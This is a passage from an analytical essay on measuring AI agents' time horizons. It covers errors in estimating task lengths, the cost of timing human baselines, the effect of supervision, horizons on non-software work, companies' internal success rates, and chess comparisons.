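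Errors in the estimated task lengths could account for some of the bend in the growth curve. Tom Cunningham of METR noted that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could make growth in 2025 look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but could not test whether METR had used more skilled baseliners for harder tasks. If it had, some of the acceleration would be hidden, because skilled people finish sooner and make long tasks look shorter than they are.

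*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) challenges the exponential interpretation. METR rejects one alternative, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also says that when only the first part of an S-curve is visible, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Superexponential curves have the same problem with the estimated date at which the time horizon becomes infinite.

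Measuring longer horizons would help to separate the possibilities, if METR could do it. After two years in the worked example, even the slower curve has reached a horizon of two working years, and the faster one is more than ten times as high. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have almost given up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are much more expensive to build and time. It might then be impossible to tell whether horizons were heading to infinity or still growing exponentially.

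## Timing tasks that take people weeks, months or years

METR had few human timings of long tasks even when the best agents had horizons of only a few hours. When it released TH1.1 in January 2026, it had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the lengths of the other 26.

| | 2025 set | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
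| Long tasks timed on people | 6 | 5 |

The number of long tasks timed on people fell by one. METR also changed the human times for 26 tasks that appear in both sets.

No task in TH1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, according to METR's later note on its modelling assumptions. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, even the longest task is therefore less than twice as long as its horizon. The 228 tasks also belong to about 80 families, some with as many as 20 similar tasks, so they provide fewer than 228 independent tests.

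METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on a few of these tasks. The model's time horizon was about 12 hours on the full set, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the 15% of tasks that are public. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks in RE-Bench, on which the model did unusually well.

Very short tasks also affected the estimate. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. These failures had a large effect because there were so few long tasks to constrain the curve.

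The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 165 days on the 2025 set and every 131 days on TH1.1. Two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter on TH1.1, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a fixed rule for selecting tasks.

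### The November 2026 update

By November, TH1.1 had become too easy for agents. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update. METR's newer set, TH2, includes tasks with much longer estimated human times than the original ones, and a few that test judgment. Faisal reports that most of TH2's human times are estimates.

The best agents' horizon was then about 40 hours, or a work week, and was doubling every 3.6 months. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that it would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Less than two months later, she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

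A time horizon has to double 2.3 times to grow from 40 hours to 200. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, agents would reach a 200-hour horizon around the end of July 2027, a few weeks after passing 167 hours, which is a working month. METR's 2025 paper projected a one-month horizon in 2030 from the slower trend at the time.

These dates assume that METR has estimated long tasks as accurately as short ones. Suppose it has the short tasks right but puts long tasks at twice their true length. A time horizon that seems to grow from 5 hours to 40 has really grown from 5 to 20, which is two doublings instead of three. If that growth took 10.8 months, the chart would show a doubling time of 3.6 months, but the true doubling time would be 5.4 months.

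If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, agents would reach each horizon one doubling later, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and METR has the fewest timings to check against for long tasks, where such an error would be largest.

### What a human timing costs

METR could pay people to do the tasks instead of estimating how long they take. The table assumes that an expert costs $300 an hour, that METR wants four attempts at each of 30 tasks, and that horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

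| Length of task | One attempt | Four attempts at 30 tasks | Growth in horizon during one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $2,400 | $288,000 | under 1% |
| 40 hours (1 week) | $12,000 | $1.4 million | 5% |
| 200 hours (5 weeks) | $60,000 | $7.2 million | 25% |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | $600,000 | $72 million | tenfold |

The human baselines in METR's 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. That would be enough time for 12 attempts at 200-hour tasks, but the plan in the table needs 120 attempts.

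The table also counts failed attempts, and about half of the attempts on the longer tasks in the 2025 paper failed. At that rate, getting four successful timings per task would take eight attempts, and timing the 200-hour tasks would cost $14.4 million.

Building the tasks costs extra. In METR's January note on limitations, Kwa wrote that the team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result, because building tasks and timing people were both so expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes each harder AI benchmark costing more than the last. The $100,000 cost of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, shocked many academics in 2024, but that sum would not pay for two attempts at a 200-hour task.

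An AI company could easily afford $7.2 million, and probably $72 million, but spending more wouldn't help one person finish a year's work any sooner. Even if METR started all 120 people on the same day, it would wait a year for the results, and by then a 40-hour horizon would have grown to about 400 hours.

If the trend continues, it is already too late for METR to time people on tasks of two years or more before agents' time horizon reaches that length. A person who began a two-year task in November 2026 would finish in November 2028, just as the horizon reached two working years. On a three-year task, the horizon would reach three working years before the person finished, and METR would have to publish it without knowing how long the task takes a person.

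Longer tasks would also change who can be recruited. An engineer with a full-time job can do an eight-hour task over a weekend, but a year-long task means leaving that job. The people willing to do that for a test, on a project nobody will use, may differ a lot from those who normally do such work.

METR would also have to decide whether the people it times may use AI. If they may, their times would depend on which models come out during a year-long task. If not, METR would have to enforce the ban for the whole year, and it would be timing people who work in a way that fewer and fewer professionals do.

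### Errors in human times

METR averages only successful attempts, which becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer because nobody can pay people to keep trying indefinitely. Suppose a typical person needs 40 hours for a task, and four in five people take between about a third of that time and three times as long, which is the spread METR's note estimates. The table shows what METR would record if it stopped paying after a fixed number of hours.

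| Time limit | People who finish | Recorded length of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 19% | 13 hours |
| 40 hours | 50% | 21 hours |
| 80 hours | 81% | 31 hours |
| 160 hours | 96% | 37 hours |

With a 40-hour limit, only the faster half of people finish and count toward the average, so the task looks about half as long as it is. METR would need to pay people to work for up to four times the typical length to estimate it fairly accurately. Underestimating a task's length also makes agents' time horizons look too short.

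People who give up cause a similar problem, but their hours can still be counted. Say two people finish a task in 20 and 40 hours, and three others stop after 40 hours without finishing. The successful attempts average 30 hours. If people are equally likely to finish in each hour they work, a better estimate is the total time everyone spent divided by the number of successes. The five people worked 180 hours for two successes, which gives 90 hours.

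In METR's data the effect is much smaller than in this example. When ErnestScribbler counted the failures, agents' horizons rose by 28–47%. Since some of those failures were unrelated to the tasks' length, the right correction for METR's existing tasks is probably between zero and those figures. It could be larger for month-long tasks, since people have more time in which to give up.

Even people who succeed at a task differ greatly in speed. If METR's baseliners are faster or slower than the skilled person it has in mind by the typical difference between people, all horizons are wrong by a factor of about 2.3. Random differences matter far less, because times that are too long partly offset times that are too short. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals of horizons only 14% wider.

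Random errors don't cancel among the longest tasks, though. There are more short tasks than long ones, so more tasks move up into the longest group by mistake than move down out of it. Suppose 100 tasks really take 8 hours and 20 really take 32. If researchers estimate 80% of each group correctly, put 10% at four times their true length and put 10% at a quarter of it, they will list 26 tasks at 32 hours. Of these, 16 take that long and 10 are 8-hour tasks with inflated estimates.

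An agent that succeeds on those ten easier tasks gets credit for doing 32-hour work. METR therefore concludes in its modelling note that the lengths of most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 are probably overestimated. Correcting for this might reduce the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. As a cruder check, METR counted every task above 8 hours as an 8-hour task, and recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. Some were still above 8 hours, so inflated lengths for the longest tasks can't fully explain the high estimates.

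The largest known difference in completion times is between newcomers to a project, whose times METR deliberately measures, and people who already know it. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code, so a 40-hour horizon might represent only two to eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

One way to compare these errors is by how long agents take to make the same difference through progress, at 3.6 months per doubling.

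| Source of error | Effect on measured horizons | Size | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed attempts | too short | 1.3 to 1.5 times | 1 to 2 months |
| Inflated lengths of the longest tasks | too long | 1.4 times | 2 months |
| Baseliners of the wrong speed | either way | 2.3 times | 4 months |
| Using newcomers' times for experienced staff | too long | 5 to 18 times | 8 to 15 months |

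None of these would overturn the conclusion that horizons have grown enormously since 2019. They matter more for estimating when an agent could take over a particular employee's work, because the last row alone could shift that estimate by a year.

### What a year-long task is

The gap between newcomers and maintainers should shrink on longer projects, because people learn while they work. Suppose a newcomer starts at a tenth of a maintainer's speed and improves steadily until they match it after three months.

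| Maintainer's time | Newcomer's time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7 days | 6.7 |
| 1 week | 20 days | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 48 days | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 278 days | 1.1 |

On a task that takes the maintainer a year (250 working days), the newcomer's slow start adds about 28 working days. For long tasks it therefore hardly matters whether METR times the maintainer or the newcomer, but the choice does affect how fast horizons seem to grow. Going from one-day to one-year tasks is a 250-fold increase in the maintainer's time, or 8 doublings, but only a 41-fold increase in the newcomer's, or 5.4 doublings. If agents took 29 months to make this progress, their doubling time would be 3.6 months measured in the maintainer's time and 5.4 months in the newcomer's.

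People also spend part of a year-long task learning. After a year, someone who was new to a software project knows the code, remembers which ideas failed and has a sense of what the users want. An eight-hour task tests very little of this learning, and a recorded time of 2,000 hours doesn't separate the time spent learning from the time spent using what was learned.

Even the instructions for such a task are hard to write. METR gives all baseliners and agents the same description and pass mark, which works for a task such as making a program run thirty times faster. But someone who spends a year building accounting software for a company may discover after a few months that many of the original requirements were wrong. Fixing the requirements in advance would make the task easier to score but less like the real job. If the requirements can change, two people who start with the same instructions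 may build different products, and their times may not measure the same task.

Help from other people also makes long tasks hard to time. Suppose an engineer spends 2,000 hours on a project, and colleagues spend another 500 reviewing the code and answering questions. The human time might be 2,000 hours if METR gives the agent the same colleagues, or 2,500 if it doesn't. An agent without them has to do all 2,500 hours of work, and some of it may be impossible because only the colleagues know the answers.

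Feedback makes the largest difference. Kwa asked whether a three-year horizon means that an agent can do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's comments along the way. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each week of making a mistake that would ruin the project if nobody noticed. Alone, it has a 0.05% chance of getting through three years of 50 weeks each, and its 50% horizon is 13.5 weeks. If a manager meets with it once a week and catches 95% of those mistakes in time, its chance of finishing rises to 69% and its 50% horizon to more than five years.

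The same agent could have a horizon of three months when it works alone and five years when somebody talks to it for an hour a week. Employers mostly want the supervised figure, since very few employees work for years without speaking to a manager. Someone worried about an agent pursuing a plan that nobody has approved needs the unsupervised figure. A published horizon would be of little use to either without a statement of how much help the agent had.

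METR could measure the supervised case by giving people and agents the same manager, but this would take a lot of the manager's time. An hour a week for three years is about 150 hours, so testing one agent on a single task would take about 1,200 hours at eight runs per task, the typical number for TH1.1. A language model could play the manager instead, but the results would then depend on how good that model was at managing.

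The amount of supervision is also hard to summarise. Kwa warns that halving the number of human interventions an AI needs may not halve the human labour, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated. A manager who once spent ten minutes a day pointing out small mistakes might instead spend a week each quarter finding out why the whole design doesn't work.

### Substitutes for timing people

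For tasks that take people weeks or more, METR will probably have to keep relying mostly on estimates of their length. When METR compared estimates with later human timings of the same tasks, 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, which is only somewhat worse than the factor of about three for a single timed attempt.

For a task that really takes 200 hours, four in five estimates would be between 50 and 800 hours, and four in five single timings would be between about 67 and 600 hours. Averaging four timings would narrow the range to roughly 120 to 330 hours. If the errors are independent, averaging about two estimates is as accurate as one timing. A timing costs $60,000, which would pay for 25 estimates even if each took an expert a full day.

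However, those error rates come from tasks that people had successfully completed, and few of those were long. Nobody has shown that experts can estimate a 200-hour task as well as a two-hour one. Greenblatt's guess for his two large software projects was 3 to 30 person-years, and at the present pace agents' time horizons take about a year to grow by that factor of ten. Experts may also share a bias, which averaging would not remove. If all 25 estimate half the true time, their average will also be half the true time.

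METR could also divide a 200-hour task into ten pieces, pay a different person to do each one, and add up their times, which would take only a few days. The total would leave out the work of choosing the pieces and fitting them together, which may be the hardest part. The method is most accurate for projects whose pieces people can do separately, but under METR's own definition, such a project isn't a single 200-hour task.

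Researchers can use records of real projects to time long tasks without paying anyone to do them. A software project's version history contains every change, with its date and author, and some companies also keep timesheets. These records cover years of work by people who knew the project and had colleagues and managers.

But a version history records the dates of changes, not the hours worked. Someone who changed the code on 200 days in a year may have spent one hour on it each day or ten. Records of completed projects also leave out abandoned ones, so they have the same bias as METR's successful baselines. If the finished code is public, agents may have seen it in training, so asking them to write it wouldn't be a fair test.

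Records might work better as a check on estimates. METR could choose completed projects with reliable timesheets, describe them to experts who don't know how long they took, and compare the experts' estimates with the recorded hours. This would measure the error in estimates for projects that take months or years, where METR has no data, and would show whether experts are consistently too optimistic. Agents wouldn't have to attempt those projects, so it wouldn't matter if they had seen the code.

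Prices are easier to obtain than hours, but there is already some evidence against using them as a substitute. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance software jobs that clients paid for. More expensive jobs should generally take longer, so agents should fail at them more often. Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and that he still doesn't know why.

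AI companies also have data on the tasks their own employees give to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on this work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam concludes that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

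The comparison is indirect because METR hadn't measured the horizons on the METR side of it. Naam inferred them from an index that combines results on many benchmarks. Employees may also ask for things that turn out to be impossible, whereas METR tries to exclude such tasks. Naam discusses this objection.

METR and the companies may also be basing their times on different people. An employee who thinks a task would take 15 minutes probably means 15 minutes for someone who knows the project, while METR's newcomers might need several hours for the same task. If the companies' figures reflect experienced employees' times, this difference alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. The remaining factor of roughly 2 to 8 would then come from errors in the conversion and real differences between METR's tasks and everyday work.

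## Why an agent can match humans at one kind of work and not another

METR's figure of about 40 hours for the best agents of November 2026 comes mostly from software tasks, and an agent's time horizon can be far shorter at other work. In its January note on limitations, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which is only slightly newer, had a horizon of almost five hours on METR's own tasks.

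The available evidence suggests that agents catch up with people at different times in different kinds of work, so no single time horizon marks human level in all of them. It also suggests that for some kinds of work, no horizon marks human level at all.

### Horizons computed from other benchmarks

In 2025 METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work from nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. The benchmarks had public scores for many models and some information, often rough, about how long the problems take people. For example, for a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics exam, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long a good student should spend on each question, based partly on having taken the exam four times.

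Some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so METR added the chance of a lucky guess, c, to its usual formula:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log h − log t))

With four possible answers, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 25%. An agent at its 50% horizon then scores 62.5%, because it knows half of the answers and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. METR also adjusted for human failures where it had data. People completed 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, so METR divided the human times by 0.72.

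Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to find both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce the published score. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. A score of 60% then gives a horizon of 7 minutes, and a score of 90% gives 77 minutes, almost five times the length of the longest task. If the true slope were 1.0, a score of 90% would give only 34 minutes. The shortcut exaggerated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, because the true slope was steeper than 0.6. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's.

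| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | measured by another method | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no usable horizon | none |

These levels are now out of date, but the comparison between kinds of work is more likely to still hold. However, METR had very few benchmarks for the kinds of work with short horizons and couldn't tell whether those horizons would catch up.

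A 50-fold gap is only 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, agents that operated computers were about two years behind agents that wrote programs. If computer use kept that pace after March 2025, its horizon would have grown 32-fold by November 2026, from a few minutes to an hour or two. A horizon 50 times as long also doesn't mean that an agent is 50 times as good. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of ability.

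Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them. An agent that understands a spreadsheet still fails if it clicks on the wrong cell. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicks can't explain the whole gap.

### Work that does not get harder with length

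Video length had little effect on success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this trend, METR calculated that the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. On another benchmark, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped only 10% between videos of a few seconds and videos of up to an hour.

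METR suspected that long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so it ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, whose creators had marked the parts of each video that a question depends on. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the data were consistent with no effect.

The likely explanation is that a longer video doesn't add steps to the task. A question such as who left the room first requires the viewer to find and compare the same few moments in a ten-minute film as in a two-hour one. A person can also skip ahead, so the video's length isn't a good estimate of how long the task takes a human. Using that length to compute a horizon would imply that a 2024 model could handle 17-hour tasks, although the model failed almost a fifth of questions about two-minute clips.

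METR found a different problem with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Weaker models did worse on questions that take people longer, but this pattern nearly disappeared for the best models. Whatever makes a question slow for people may no longer have limited these models, or faulty questions may have caused many of their remaining failures, since a wrong answer key makes an agent fail a short question as easily as a long one. METR proposed a further analysis to find out which explanation was true for o3-mini, an OpenAI model. When length predicts success this poorly, METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers instead of a horizon.

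### Why programming and mathematics came first

AI agents have long time horizons in both programming and mathematics. In both fields, a computer can check many of the results, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning on huge numbers of problems without asking a person to grade each attempt.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports this explanation. The research institute, which tracks AI progress, found that improvement had sped up on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, but didn't find the same speedup on a fourth, WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives models no external tools, so it differs from the conditions in which developers had recently trained them. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results on WeirdML V2, so it could have missed a change. It still warns that progress may not have sped up on work whose results are harder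 to check.

METR's own tasks have the same bias. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out in April 2026 that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. METR agrees and sees no easy solution. Companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so to avoid overestimating what agents do in practice, METR would have to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than those companies train on.

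Even in programming, passing an automatic check can be much easier than doing the job well. METR's *Notes* summarise a study using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs in which a repair succeeds if it passes the project's tests. Maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the repairs that passed. If they refused half at every task length, an agent that passed every test would satisfy them only 50% of the time, and one that sometimes failed the tests would have no 50% horizon by their standard. METR adds that human feedback could improve the agents' results, as it does for a new employee who gets comments on a first attempt.

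### Tasks that need judgment

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included work that no program can grade. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, also describes clear progress on this task. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America doesn't explain the bar. The two findings are compatible if a design can clear the bar by being a respectable attempt, even when it isn't useful enough for METR to run.

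A time horizon would not show this progress because it counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. If success means a useful evaluation, models scored zero in both years. Such a measure could stay at zero until shortly before models become good at the task, then rise quickly.

It is also unclear how well people would do, since the standard for the designs was what METR's own staff would find useful, and many competent researchers from elsewhere might not meet it either. Newsroom America reports a direct comparison with people only for scoring philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person minutes or hours, far less than the 40 hours of the software horizon. So an agent can complete week-long tasks of one kind and still be below human level at a fairly short task of another.

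These comparisons get harder once models are good. If an argument's correct score is the average of several experts' scores, a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

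### Success rates inside AI companies

AI companies can observe how well agents do work that somebody wants done. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finished tasks from its researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures.

| Human time of the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
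| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If each range is treated as its middle length, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula converts these rates into rough horizons. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, which is a doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew by only 30%, from 13 to 16 minutes. These figures are approximate because each comes from a line through only two points, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far from the measured range.

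The averages combine very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If researchers delegated only those two kinds of work, raising the share of checks from 20% to 60% would lift the average success rate from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the gain could come from better choices about what to delegate. The changed mix could also hide progress if researchers gave better agents harder tasks.

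Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and doesn't require any particular success rate. Extending the October line to a 24-hour task gives a success rate of about 17%, so agents would finish some delegated tasks of that length.

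OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. In interviews, some criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people's advantage in ideas would last.

Google's evidence is similar where it overlaps. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI was not significantly accelerating AI research from start to finish, but was automating some components of it while people remained involved. Naam's nine-minute estimate for Google comes from the company's data on Gemini 4 Argon.

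Another measure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic weights each task by how long it takes people, and Claude provides some of the ratings. The estimate measures how much work the company gives its agents, but not how often they fail, so it can't be converted to a time horizon.

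### The 33-fold gap

Naam uses the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart exaggerates what AI can do. He extrapolated 80% horizons for the same models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and they were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied ratios of 111 and 114. When Naam instead used the best model available on September 1, which had an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, the ratios were 133 and 177. He also found that the gap was widening.

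The choice of 80% matters a lot here. At 50%, the October rates give a horizon of about 2.2 hours, compared with METR's 40 hours on its newest tasks. The difference between newcomers' and maintainers' times could by itself account for most or all of this 18-fold gap. The gap at 50% was still widening, but slowly. OpenAI's horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.8-fold in that time.

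Naam considers three replies, two of which concern the index and Anthropic's lead. The first is that the Epoch index may not be the right way to extrapolate METR's results. This is a fair objection, since an index built from ordinary benchmarks inherits whatever makes them easier than real work. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. That might explain part of the 133-fold gap, because September's best model could have been Anthropic's, but it can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's models with their own predicted horizons.

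The remaining reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows. If the same share of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, the agents would have a higher success rate on the possible tasks than on all tasks, and their horizons would be longer.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
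|---|---|---|
| none | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 77 minutes |

Impossible tasks affect the 80% horizon most, because an agent that can't do a fifth of its tasks can't succeed on more than 80% of them, however short the tasks are. They also make improvement look smaller. The measured 80% horizon grew by 30% from March to October. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon on the others would have more than doubled, from 19 minutes to 44 minutes.

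Even so, a share of 30% would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap only to about sevenfold. His comparison is good evidence that a company can't expect its agents to match the success rate on METR's chart when it gives them arbitrary tasks of the same length as METR's horizon. It is weaker evidence that agents have stopped improving on real work, because the slow growth he emphasises results partly from using the 80% mark.

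### Working with 200-hour agents

A longer horizon on well-defined tasks would still change how people work. *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (METR, 2026) describes a March 2026 exercise in which three METR researchers kept their real priorities but pretended to have agents with a horizon of about 200 hours, and spent two hours working out what they would do with them. METR expected such agents to exist in 12 to 18 months.

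Kwa, who ran the exercise, guessed that research went about three times as fast as usual. The researchers no longer had time to think about an idea for days before trying it, because the imagined agents could build a first version within hours. The researchers spent their time understanding the results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and checking the agents' work when it was near the limit. They also had to find enough work for the agents to do overnight. The agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work by morning, but only on some kinds of task.

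Kwa guessed that research speed rises with the horizon to the power of 0.3 or 0.4. The best agents then had a horizon of about 12 hours. A 200-hour horizon is about 17 times as long, so research would be 2.3 to 3.1 times as fast under this rule. Doubling the horizon would make research only 23–32% faster.

No agent did any of this work, and Kwa cautioned that the exercise wasn't realistic enough to establish the rule. The rule also can't hold at every horizon length, since it implies that an infinite horizon would make research infinitely fast. Researchers would still need time to decide what to try and to understand the results. If that takes a third of their time now, agents that did everything else instantly and perfectly would make them three times as fast, and increasing the agents' horizon further wouldn't help.

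### An infinite horizon in one part of a job

Most jobs combine several kinds of work, so an agent's horizon for the whole job depends on the kind it does worst. Suppose an agent never fails at programming, however long the task, but has a 50% horizon of four hours for research judgment. If a project needs both and judgment makes up a tenth of the human time, the agent's 50% horizon for the project is 40 hours, because a 40-hour project includes four hours of judgment. When an agent fails at only one kind of work, its horizon for the project is its horizon for that work divided by that work's share of the human time.

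| Share of judgment in the project | 50% horizon for the whole project |
|---|---|
| 1% | 400 hours |
| 10% | 40 hours |
| 25% | 16 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |

Further progress in programming can't lengthen any of these horizons. Doubling the horizon for judgment would double all of them.

An agent with an infinite horizon in every part of a job can still have a finite horizon for the whole job. Take the agent whose success rate starts near 100% and levels off at 60% as tasks get longer, which gives it an infinite 50% horizon. Suppose it performs this way at both programming and judgment, and each takes half of the project's time. If its failures in the two halves are independent, its success rate on long projects approaches 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and its 50% horizon for the whole project is about five and a half weeks. If its failures in the two halves always occurred on the same projects, its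 success rate would level off at 60% and its horizon would stay infinite.

A person can do the part of a project that the agent does badly, so the agent makes the person faster without replacing them. If judgment takes a tenth of the project's time and agents do the rest instantly, one person can finish at most ten times as many projects. The limit is lower if the person also has to check the agents' work.

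Little is known about how much this matters for other occupations. METR noted in 2025 that management and nursing were the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that the benchmarks it had examined tested hardly any of the main skills either job requires. An agent with an infinite time horizon on software tasks would take over almost none of the work of a nurse who spends most of the day with patients.

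## Tasks that no human has completed

METR defines a task's length as the time that successful people needed to complete it, or an estimate of that time. If nobody has completed a task, METR has no times to average, so the task has no length.

An agent's results on tasks that no human has completed can't affect its time horizon. Suppose two agents both complete every task that people have ever completed. One can do nothing more, while the other also proves a hundred theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove. Both have a success rate of 100% at every task length, so both have an infinite time horizon at every success threshold.

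The same gap affects agents with finite horizons. An agent with a 40-hour horizon that has settled a famous conjecture ranks below an agent with an 80-hour horizon that has never discovered anything. Ord made the related point in 2025 that AI can quickly do some tasks that would take people an extremely long time, so human time alone can't explain every improvement in AI.

### Chess above human strength

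Chess engines overtook the best human players decades ago. According to Epoch AI, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu argues that a time horizon based on chess would have been hours or days for the programs of the early 1990s and would be decades for modern ones. Epoch AI calls the modern figure likely false, although nobody has data on how well people play when they can think for years. It also calls the link between playing strength and thinking time speculative.

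Chess players' Elo ratings are based on their results against one another. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, the best human rating was 2,851 when engines passed it, and the best engine had reached 3,558 by July 2020. The two ratings come from different lists, so the 707-point gap is approximate. Taken literally, it means that the human would score less than 2% of the game points.

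Converting the gap into human time requires an assumption about how much a person's rating improves with each doubling of thinking time. The table starts from a player rated 2,851 with two hours for a game.

| Rating points gained per doubling | Thinking time needed to reach 3,558 |
|---|---|
| 100 every time | 270 hours (7 work weeks) |
| 70 every time | 2,200 hours (1.1 working years) |
| 50 every time | 36,000 hours (18 working years) |
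| 100 at first, then 90% of the previous gain | 6,400 hours (3.2 working years) |
| 100 at first, then 80% of the previous gain | never |

In the last row, the gains add up to 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 points, which isn't enough. Shrinking gains are plausible, because a player with a week for one move will soon have examined the promising lines, and more time won't correct a wrong idea of which positions are good. The same engine could therefore have a horizon of seven weeks, 18 years or infinity, depending on how quickly the gains shrink, which nobody has measured.

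If a person with unlimited time can try every strategy, as Lifland assumes, then mastering chess would take a finite amount of time. There are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so an immortal player who examined one per second could work out perfect play in about 10^37 years. But this is the time needed to solve chess, and it would be the same whichever engine the player was preparing to face, so it can't show that one engine is stronger than another.

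### Three conjectures that AI disproved in 2026

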